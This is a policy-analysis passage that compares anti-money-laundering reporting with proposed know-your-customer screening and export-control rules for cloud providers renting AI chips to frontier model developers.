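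Both results can be true, because most agents can use some reports even if most reports are never used. The 4% figure probably understates use, since an agent can read a report in FinCEN's database without calling the bank. The banks behind that figure reviewed around 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 SARs, so roughly 1 alert in 25 became a report and perhaps 1 in 600 led to a call.

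FinCEN's newer figures look much more favourable. Government users searched the data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. About 1,400 users answered a satisfaction survey, and 86% of respondents said the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination. But the search count doesn't show how many searches found anything useful, and the survey reached only people who already use the system. FinCEN also warns that the low response rate may limit what the survey can show.

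The best evidence comes from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), because they record how their cases begin. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one Bank Secrecy Act report connected with the main suspect. Such a report does not necessarily indicate suspicion, because banks file one on anyone who deposits more than $10,000 in cash, and two-thirds of the cases involved a report of that kind. The head of the unit, Guy Ficco, described the data as "often the first signal that something isn't right", according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. But only 11.7% of the investigations originated from a bank's filing, and about nine in ten of these began with a suspicious activity report (SAR).

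FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes, covering financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational organised crime, add up to about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that named FBI suspects, or 0.4% of the reports filed that year. The share of reports that prove useful is higher, because other agencies also use them and a report may become useful years later. Even if it were ten times higher, most reports would still have gone unused.

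The reports were clearly useful to the FBI. They were linked to 47.6% of its active drug and organised-crime investigations and 38.8% of those into complex financial crime, though only 15.1% of those into international terrorism. Investigators would probably use a compute regulator's records similarly, consulting them often once they had a suspect but much less often identifying a suspect from them.

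### How much criminal money is caught

Critics usually judge the system by the share of criminal money that governments seize. *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes* (UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011) compiled earlier estimates of criminal income and concluded that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's output. Governments probably seized or froze about 0.2% of that money.

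In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Ronald Pol (2020) compared the sums governments recover with estimates of criminal income, and estimated that the whole policy has less than a 0.1% effect on criminal finances. He also argued that compliance costs businesses more than a hundred times what governments recover.

Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so these percentages are very rough. The UN office's range was 2.1% to 4% of world output. But even if the true amount were half the estimate, the seizure rate would still be only 0.4%, rather than 0.2%.

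A better objection is that seizure is the wrong thing to measure. An investigator may use a SAR to convict a fraudster who has already spent the money, and that conviction won't appear in the seizure figures. Neither will deterrence. If bank checks force a drug dealer to pay a professional launderer a larger commission, or to leave his cash in a warehouse, he profits less from his crime even though no government has seized anything. The system could therefore be doing more than the seizure rates suggest, but someone would still have to measure the deterrence, which is hard because it consists of transactions that never took place.

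Speed seems to make a large difference. FinCEN runs a programme to recover money lost to online fraud, such as when a company is tricked into paying a false invoice. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million through it, and FinCEN's partners froze half of that. These cases begin with a victim who notices the theft and reports it quickly, whereas no victim alerts the bank when a drug dealer deposits his takings.

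For compute, the share of investigations that start with a report is more relevant than the seizure rate, because a regulator would want to learn of a dangerous project while it was still under way, and there would be no money to recover. The IRS figure of 11.7% is therefore a more useful guide, though the agency's ordinary work is following money.

### How TD Bank saved money on monitoring

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to keep a proper AML programme. Fortune (2024) reported that it was the first US bank to plead guilty to a laundering conspiracy. The penalties totalled $3.1 billion.

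TD Bank's managers held down the cost of compliance. Between January 2014 and October 2023, the bank failed to update its anti-money-laundering programme to address known risks, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. Senior executives followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm". According to Fortune, this meant the budget was not to increase from year to year, although the bank's profits and exposure to crime were growing.

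The bank saved money by leaving whole types of transaction out of its monitoring software, including domestic electronic transfers between banks and most cheques. From January 2018 to April 2024, the software did not monitor 92% of the bank's transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) also discusses the 92% figure.

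Most of that was certainly honest business, but FinCEN found that the bank had wilfully failed to file SARs on thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. Some employees could see what was happening without any software. During one large laundering scheme, a manager wrote to a colleague, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

FinCEN had already penalised TD in 2013 for failing to file SARs, as its later order recounts. The bank could easily afford that penalty of $37.5 million. The 2024 penalties, by contrast, exceeded the $2.3 billion that its American business had earned the year before. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, its main US supervisor, also capped the bank's assets, and Financial Services Perspectives (2024) argues that this may hurt the bank more than the fines. The eventual punishment was severe, but it came ten years after the executives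 started saving money, and they may have thought it would never come.

The case also shows why this kind of under-reporting is hard to catch. A transaction that nobody monitors produces no alert, so examiners have no decision to question. Regulators found that TD's programme had looked adequate on paper. A cloud provider could similarly leave certain kinds of account out of its checks and still have perfect records on the rest.

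TD may be an extreme case, but UBS Financial Services, a broker-dealer, is also a repeat offender. In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on the firm in its second action against it, Morrison Foerster reports.

### Banks that drop whole classes of customers

Banks can also reduce their risk of a penalty by avoiding the customers most likely to cause one. Closing or refusing accounts for a whole class of customers, without judging each case, is called de-risking. It commonly affects money-transfer companies, small foreign banks and charities that work in war zones.

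*Bank Secrecy Act* (GAO, 2018) reports a survey of banks along the US border with Mexico, where cash businesses and drug money are both common. Between 2014 and 2016, an estimated 80% had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The same share had limited or refused accounts for customers who would draw closer attention from AML examiners. The survey had a margin of error of 11 percentage points, and some of those accounts no doubt belonged to criminals. The second result is more informative because it concerns the burden of oversight rather than the customers' conduct.

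Banks more often delay charities' transfers than refuse to serve them. Eckert, Guinane and Hall (2017) found in *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. Slow transfers were among the most common complaints, while about 6% had lost an account.

De-risking has also affected whole countries. A small foreign bank usually needs an account at a large international one, called a correspondent bank, to make payments in dollars. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the network of correspondent banks shrank by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of the payments it carried rose. It shrank more in countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance.

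In 2014 the supervisor of Merchants Bank of California ordered it to tighten its AML controls. In February 2015 the bank closed the accounts of companies that people in the United States used to send money to relatives in Somalia. By estimates at the time, the bank had handled more than half of these transfers, and Somalia had very few alternatives.

How much of this is due to AML law is disputed. The Treasury Department concluded in its *De-risking Strategy* (2023) that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. But compliance costs and expected penalties reduce an account's profitability. A money-transfer company might bring a bank a few thousand dollars a year in fees, while HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle a laundering case in 2012. Even a very small chance of such a penalty would outweigh the fees, as it did for the cloud provider in the earlier example.

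De-risking can also defeat the purpose of the checks. A money-transfer company that loses its bank may carry cash or go to a bank that asks fewer questions, and investigators can then no longer follow its transactions. A developer refused by every careful cloud provider could become harder to find in the same way.

### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

Since 2025, US regulators have been trying to reduce banks' paperwork, arguing that much of it does little to catch criminals. FinCEN and the banking agencies began in October 2025 with new guidance on suspicious activity reports. According to KPMG, the guidance does not change any legal duty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would ease burdens without undermining law enforcement.

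Part of the guidance concerns structuring. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that a bank needs to report cash transactions near $10,000 only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the currency report. A bank need not report a restaurant merely because it deposits $9,500 every Friday. The Ohio company's bank would probably still report it, because the company made nine such deposits in two weeks and sent the money abroad.

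Compliance work can grow without any change in the law. FinCEN once suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Doeren Mayhew's *Suspicious Activity Governance* quotes FinCEN's later admission that "over time, this suggestion had become interpreted as a requirement or expectation". Banks had set up regular reviews of accounts they had already reported. FinCEN's later guidance makes clear that they don't have to carry out a separate review each time.

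It also tells banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file. This saves work on the large majority of alerts, which do not lead to a filing. But examiners could also use those notes to tell a considered decision from a careless one, so losing them may weaken supervision somewhat.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change, which is not yet final. It would set new standards for AML programmes, replacing those proposed in 2024, to make banks focus on their riskiest customers and produce information that law enforcement can use. Once a bank had properly established a programme, supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it (FinCEN, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed similar rules in July, which distinguish "significant or systemic" failures from "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Bessent said the reform was about keeping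 criminals out, "not burying America's banks in more red tape" (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), the essential structure of the programmes would stay the same.

Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reports a debate over whether this would make supervision smarter or weaker. TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored, which would count as a systemic failure under almost any reading, so supervisors could still punish it. But they might find such a failure later, because a large failure often shows up first as a series of small ones, and supervisors would have less power to act on those.

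In November 2026 FinCEN also proposed that banks should no longer have to collect the same owners' details each time a company opens another account. This would make permanent an exemption FinCEN had already granted. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change because the repetition annoyed customers and was of little value.

Other parts of the same proposal have more to do with immigration, and carry out an executive order on the financial risks that the administration associates with people who lack permission to work in the United States. The proposal would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status where other risk factors justify it, and would stop them from accepting a taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number when they identify a company's owners. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale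 warns banks that Congress, the states or a later administration may question why they collected this information and whether it helped immigration enforcement. A duty to identify customers can serve purposes that its original supporters never had in mind, and customer files at cloud providers could be put to new uses just as easily.

The government has given up a source of information that banks had hoped to use. In its 2016 assessment of the United States, FATF criticised the lack of reliable information on who owns American companies. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to a FinCEN database. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies and US owners and announced that it would delete what they had already submitted, according to the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership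 Reporting Requirements*. Bessent called the requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. Some foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

*Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that banks had expected the database to help with their own ownership checks. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to restore the reporting duty and stop the deletion, arguing that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the statute, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Unless the states win, a bank that wants to know who owns the company in Ohio will still depend mainly on what the company tells it.

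## How would a compute provider screen an AI customer?

A cloud provider that had to identify its customers would, like a bank, have difficulty verifying who owns them, because it too would depend largely on what companies say about themselves. But it would know more than a bank about what the customer is buying, since the customer's work runs on its machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed using this knowledge. The US government would set a compute threshold so high that only developers of the most capable models would reach it. Providers would check the identity, owners and purposes of customers above the threshold, keep records on them, and report any that matched a government description of high risk.

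At the time, a bill in Congress would have stopped Chinese companies from using controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim preferred monitoring because a ban might push Chinese developers towards other suppliers.

Heim, Egan and colleagues widened the scheme the following year. Besides keeping records and enforcing rules, providers would protect customers' models from theft and verify what customers say about their work. Verification is the most ambitious of these roles. If a developer told the regulator that it had trained several small models rather than one large one, for example, its provider would check whether its usage fitted that claim. Heim and colleagues offered this as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy. More recently, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) turned parts of it into step-by-step instructions for enforcing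 export controls.

Suppose a young company that nobody at the provider has heard of asks to rent 25,000 AI chips for about four months.

### Is the order large enough to check?

The provider first has to estimate how much computation the customer's order involves. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The most discussed threshold is 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above that level.

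Avellar and Grunewald calculate the total number of operations by multiplying a chip's peak speed by its utilisation (the share of that speed it achieves in practice), the number of seconds it runs and the number of chips. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, would perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40% utilisation.

- Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.
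- A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- With 25,000 chips, that takes about 2,800 hours, or 116 days.

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but about 38,000 would be enough if each chip's peak speed is taken to be 10^15 operations per second.

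The newsletter article *Neoclouds* cites an index that put the rent for an H100 at about $2.65 an hour in May 2026. At that price, the company's run would cost $184 million. The table compares the run with three other hypothetical jobs on the same chips.

| Job | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | Operations | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 25,000 | 116 days | 69 million | 10^26 | $184 million |
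| Smaller training run | 1,000 | 29 days | 690,000 | 10^24 | $1.8 million |
| Fine-tuning | 64 | 3 days | 4,600 | 7 × 10^21 | $12,000 |
| Running a popular model for the public | 25,000 | 116 days | 69 million | similar or fewer | $184 million |

Any provider would notice an order as large as the company's. It is about a quarter the size of the largest contracts that *Neoclouds* describes, which cover roughly 100,000 chips. Egan and Heim point out that a customer usually has to negotiate such an order with a sales team and reserve the chips in advance. The customer also wants the chips in one place, with very fast connections between them. The provider therefore knows the size of the job before it starts and can make its checks then.

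Fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model with a smaller set of data. The job in the table uses about one fifteen-thousandth of the threshold, and on a bill it would look like other small orders. It may still matter for safety, because a threshold selects developers by size, which is only a rough guide to danger. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models that don't need much compute already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, and they leave those models to other safeguards.

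Inference, or running a finished model to answer users' requests, is difficult for the opposite reason. It can use as much compute as any training run, and the bill would be identical. Even a customer with far fewer chips eventually reaches the threshold. Keeping about 8,000 H100s busy for a year adds up to 10^26 operations, whether they train one model or answer questions from the public. OpenAI, which has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, would reach that total in less than two days. The provider therefore learns nothing new when customers like these cross the threshold.

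Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, which was more plausible in 2023, when a GPT-4-scale run was exceptional. They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Avellar and Grunewald suggest counting a customer's usage by the quarter instead of adding it up indefinitely. That would exclude many steady users, but the limit would have to be lower than 10^26, because the company's 25,000 chips would complete only about four-fifths of their run in a quarter.

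There are two more reasons to treat the total with caution. The provider knows the chip-hours exactly but has to estimate how much of the chips' capacity the customer used. And Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers experiment first. So a customer that has used 10^26 operations may have used only a quarter of them in its final training run.

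When a customer orders compute in stages, Egan and Heim would have the provider keep a running total of the compute used, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the company rented its 25,000 chips week by week, the warnings would come on about day 58 and day 93. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

### Who is the customer, and what are the chips for?

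The provider already has the company's name, address, payment details and the IP addresses its staff connect from through account and billing records. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this. Egan and Heim propose that the provider also ask for proof of incorporation, a tax number and lists of directors and senior managers. It would also collect each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, then check the answers against official registers.

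One of those registers was going to be the federal database of company owners, due to open a few months after Egan and Heim wrote. They hoped it would make shell companies less useful. FinCEN has exempted US companies from it, so a provider would need another way to find out who owns an American customer.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using commercial platforms that search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. They rate these checks as moderately effective, because a sophisticated buyer can evade them and the results depend on the quality of the platforms' data. Heim and colleagues mention that banks vet risky clients more thoroughly by commissioning intelligence reports on them or their owners. A compute provider could hardly do that for thousands of small accounts, but it seems reasonable for a $184 million order.

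The provider would also have to ask whether the customer will use the chips itself. Egan and Heim propose that the provider look into anyone the customer sublets the chips to.

The provider would next check what the customer plans to do with the compute. It can infer some of this from the order form, because a customer that wants tens of thousands of chips on a fast network is probably planning to train a large model. For anything more specific, the provider has to ask for a declaration, which Avellar and Grunewald would have it compare with the customer's line of business. If a small biology laboratory ordered a very large amount of compute, for example, someone should ask why. Avellar and Grunewald consider this check weak on its own, since a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the order.

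An AI start-up can be truthful about its purpose. The company in the example says that it is training a general-purpose model, which is plausible and lawful. The provider's records do not show whether the training data include virus genomes or what safety tests the company intends to run.

### What can the provider see while the chips are running?

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often record how busy the chips are and how much data passes between machines, mainly to improve their service. Keeping these records for a regulator would take little new equipment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the use of billing records and similar data as possible today. The main gap is that each provider sees only its own customers, and none sees what developers do in their own data centres.

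The data can help tell training from inference, which the bill cannot. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. For example, Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s. Inference uses power less regularly. If the company had said it was only running a finished model, months of steady, near-full power use would give the provider a reason to ask again.

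Heim and colleagues proposed automating the comparison. The provider would record what known jobs look like on its own machines, train software to recognise them, and use the software to check customers' declarations. In earlier research, similar software identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, where programs and machines vary more. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer.

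In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested screening against customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did so soon afterwards in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip and took readings such as power, temperature and memory use once a second. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which it had not seen before.

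Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, obtained a similar result by measuring the electricity supply of a single H200 chip. They distinguished training, inference and other computing from one another with 97% accuracy. An outside inspector could use this method without relying on the operator's software.

These are good results, but a provider would still get many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who say they are not training models, and 20 of them are lying without disguising their work. The software would catch nearly all 20 and also flag about 30 honest customers. The provider could question that many customers, but they are too many to report to the authorities or cut off without further inquiry. The largest machines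 in the experiments had only eight chips, compared with 25,000 in the order. The software did especially well on jobs that used several chips, so it may do better at a larger scale, but someone would have to test that.

Even perfect software of this kind would only show that the customer was training a model. To find out what the model was learning, the provider would have to read the customer's code and data. Providers promise not to do this, and some sell "confidential computing", which uses chip features to prevent it. Heim and colleagues hope that the same features could one day let a customer prove a single fact, such as that it had run a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

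Misuse of a finished model would be even harder to notice. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that someone using a lot of inference for a dangerous task, such as finding weaknesses in software, may not use an unusual enough amount to attract a provider's attention. The paper also notes an objection that customer checks in the cloud conflict with privacy rules.

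### What would the provider report, and what would happen next?

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would report a customer that matched the government's high-risk profile. The profile might include being on a sanctions or export-control list, having directors with ties to a country of concern, sending large amounts of data to such a country, or receiving money from an unclear source. It might also include requesting far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

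Most of these signs concern foreign connections, so a provider relying on them would probably miss the American start-up with the pathogen model. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers should instead report when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a customer has broken a rule or standard. That could cover the start-up, but only if a rule prohibited what it was doing and its provider could detect it.

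Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud providers report each customer's total compute use twice a year, whether or not they suspect anything. Their proposal assumes that the government has limited how much compute certain customers may buy. Reporting twice a year suits an annual or quarterly limit, but it is slow for stopping a particular training run. If the company started its 116-day run just after one report, the run would finish more than two months before the next.

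The regulator could then question the company, investigate it, or tell the provider to act. Egan and Heim want the regulator to be able to make a provider pause or end service to a customer that violates the scheme. Heim and colleagues add milder measures, such as reducing the number of chips the customer can use or stopping one job while leaving the rest of the account open. Providers can already close an account easily, but they cannot reliably block a particular model because recognising it would require looking at the customer's code or data.

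*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter version, in which providers around the world would log all use and refuse compute above the threshold to anyone they had not verified. Regulators would inspect their customer files, usage logs and system settings. This would make it harder for a provider to neglect its duties but would also require many more inspectors with technical training.

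Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS could supply them. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but they think this would not fully close the gap even if Congress agreed. They would therefore let private auditors, accredited by BIS, do much of the checking. No such accreditation system exists yet.

### When several providers share the work

All these steps assume the customer places its whole order through one account at one provider. It could instead split the order among several providers, or among several accounts at the same provider. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that customers who look separate may be working for a single actor. A provider can check its own accounts for such links, as it already does to catch people who break its terms of service, but it can't check a competitor's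 accounts.

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold would make it impractical for a developer to stay below it by dividing work among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above what the current generation needs, a developer of the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. Heim and colleagues thought it would be hard to find that many with enough chips.

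Dividing a training run among providers to stay under the threshold at each one is probably easier now. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips and rated 84 of them. Many are no doubt too small to host a share of such a run, but the number that are large enough could still be well above ten. A developer whose run was only slightly over the threshold would need far fewer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that newer training methods need less communication between sites, which makes division more feasible, though it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try.

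The obvious remedy is for providers to share information about their customers, as banks may do. Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict this because the providers are rivals. They recommend official guidance or a statutory exemption. They also mention a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing any others. It would find a customer that used the same name at both providers, but would miss one that used a different shell company at each, unless the ownership checks had already connected those companies.

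### What a chip firm can see

If the young company bought its chips instead of renting them, nobody could count its operations. Nvidia could check the buyer only if it sold the chips directly. Avellar and Grunewald note that distributors usually sell through resellers, a network of small firms scattered around the world, and each resale takes the chips further from anyone who knows Nvidia's original customer.

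An exporter could follow the paperwork, from invoices to warehouse receipts, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this as weak because documents are easy to forge. Inspecting the data centre is much better, though inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of the missing ones.

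Location verification would let the chip firm or a regulator check where a chip is without visiting it. Each chip holds a secret key that identifies it. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge that only the holder of the key can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

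A measurement from one landmark narrows the chip's location only to a circle on the map. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how to combine measurements from several landmarks to estimate the chip's position. The method is less precise than GPS, and a chip near a border may need further checks. But it is harder to fake than a location that the chip's owner reports, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

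The technique is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. A rudimentary version already exists for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. A determined evader might still distort the timing or take control of a landmark.

The chip also has to be switched on and connected. If a smuggler diverted chips during shipping, the only sign would be that they didn't respond, and the regulator would need a register of where every chip should be to notice. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a low-tech supplement. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners a day or two to send those chips to the nearest US embassy or consulate. Data centres replace faulty chips all the time, so this should not disrupt them much.

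*5G CATS* (2026) notes that current location schemes only report whether a chip is inside the permitted area, and leave any response to the exporter, the regulator or an inspector. They also don't reveal who is using the chip. When a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips stay where the seller said they would be, which is why BIS needed a separate rule on remote access. Location also adds very little to the search for dangerous AI development, because the start-up with the pathogen model can keep its chips at its registered address in California.

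### How far the comparison with banks holds

In some ways a cloud provider's task is easier than a bank's. A large bank monitors millions of accounts for sums as small as $5,000. A provider with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have perhaps a few dozen customers to examine closely, each spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That is few enough for people to review, and the provider usually has weeks of negotiation to do it. It also measures usage precisely for billing, and can stop a customer's work while it is in progress.

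But a bank's staff have a much better idea of what they are looking for. Any trained reviewer would recognise the pattern in the Ohio company's cash deposits, because banks and investigators have seen thousands of similar cases. Nobody has a comparable collection of cases for dangerous AI development. Egan and Heim's list of high-risk signs is a reasonable first attempt, but it borrows heavily from sanctions and export controls. An enormous order from a new company might look alarming, but it could also come from a successful start-up that has just raised money. Heim and colleagues also expect the computing patterns that reveal a large training run to change as developers adopt new methods and chips.

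A bank's report also refers to a possible crime, so the investigator who receives it knows what to look for and which charges could follow. Training a very large model, however, is generally lawful. Since November 2026, a provider can cite the remote access rule when a customer has a Chinese parent company, as Morrison Foerster describes. If the concern is that an American customer's model could be dangerous, the provider may have only that concern to report, and the official who receives the report might have the power only to ask the customer to explain.

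Banks also answer to supervisors who have examined them regularly for decades. Egan and Heim acknowledged that no established body polices access to the cloud for AI, and proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department. They cited the early years of the Bank Secrecy Act as a warning. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the duty to report, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

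## What screening does the law already require of chip and cloud firms?

Chip firms and cloud providers already have to screen some of their customers, mostly under US export control law. The broadest duty comes from the remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued the rule and has to enforce it, but said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

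### Who needs a licence

The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental service. It applies when a firm exports advanced chips, ships them from one foreign country to another, or changes their user or purpose within a foreign country. The rule's text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a licence if the firm has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

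An operator in Japan might order 2,000 Nvidia H100s from a server maker and plan to rent 900 of them to a Singapore company whose parent is in Shanghai. If the server maker knows this, it needs a licence before it ships the chips. If the operator plans to rent the company only 500, the server maker doesn't need one. But if the operator wants to rent the company another 400 a year later, the operator itself needs a licence, even though it already has the chips.

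BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain controlled American chips. Export law often exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that firms can't rely on that exemption here.

The rule has a large gap within the United States. It restricts shipments to overseas data centres, so an operator in Virginia could apparently rent the same 900 chips to the same Singapore company without a licence. The gap may be less worrying because the US government can inspect an American data centre more easily than one in Malaysia, but it would have to know that the company was renting chips there.

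### How many chips reach the threshold

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. TPP is the measure of chip power in US export rules, and it equals a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,824. Reaching the threshold takes far fewer newer chips than H100s.

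| Nvidia chip | Approximate speed (trillions of operations per second) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | about 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | about 330 |
| Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | about 86 |

The Rubin row uses the speed that Nvidia advertises for training. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so one rack would stay below the threshold and two would exceed it.

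Renting 760 H100s at $2.65 an hour each would cost about $17.6 million a year, so the rule doesn't affect small customers. But it does cover customers far below the threshold of 10^26 operations that Egan and Heim had in mind, which 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than ten years to reach. The 25,000-chip order in the earlier example is about 33 times the limit.

A customer below the limit can still train a large model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips with the same peak speed as the H100. With 750 such chips, just under the limit, a developer could repeat that training in about five months.

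The rule sets a limit on computing capacity, not on the total number of operations. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for three years does not. The threshold is easy to apply because the provider only has to count chips, without estimating utilisation or keeping a running total.

Counting is harder when an operator has several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Japanese operator rented out 500 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka, it would need a licence only if the sites were linked. Large cloud companies usually link their sites, so the limit may be much tighter for them than for small ones.

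It is also unclear whether an operator should count each Chinese customer separately. The rule's summary refers to supplying "companies", but its explanation of the licence requirement refers to "an entity". An operator with three unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 300 H100s, would exceed the limit only if their chips were counted together. A cautious operator would count them that way.

A developer can exploit the way the rule counts chips by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model across these providers, but it could run a finished model on all of them because each site can serve different users. So the rule probably limits large training runs better than inference, although BIS cites both training and running advanced models as reasons for it.

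### What a firm must find out about its customers

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip manufacturers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or an embargoed country. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in those countries must identify their end users.

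This is effectively a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, but the ownership test differs from a bank's. A US bank looks for anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, while a compute provider has to identify the company's ultimate parent and where that parent is based. A company with five Chinese shareholders who own 20% each may have no parent. The provider's need for a licence would then probably depend on where the company itself is headquartered, though the provider would still be expected to notice the Chinese ownership.

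The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define "knowledge" broadly to include "awareness of a high probability" that something is true. An official can infer that awareness from a firm's conscious disregard of facts or its wilful avoidance of them. This mostly removes the problem that the online service Prodigy faced, where a company was safer if it never looked. A server maker can't protect itself by declining to ask the Japanese operator who its tenants will be.

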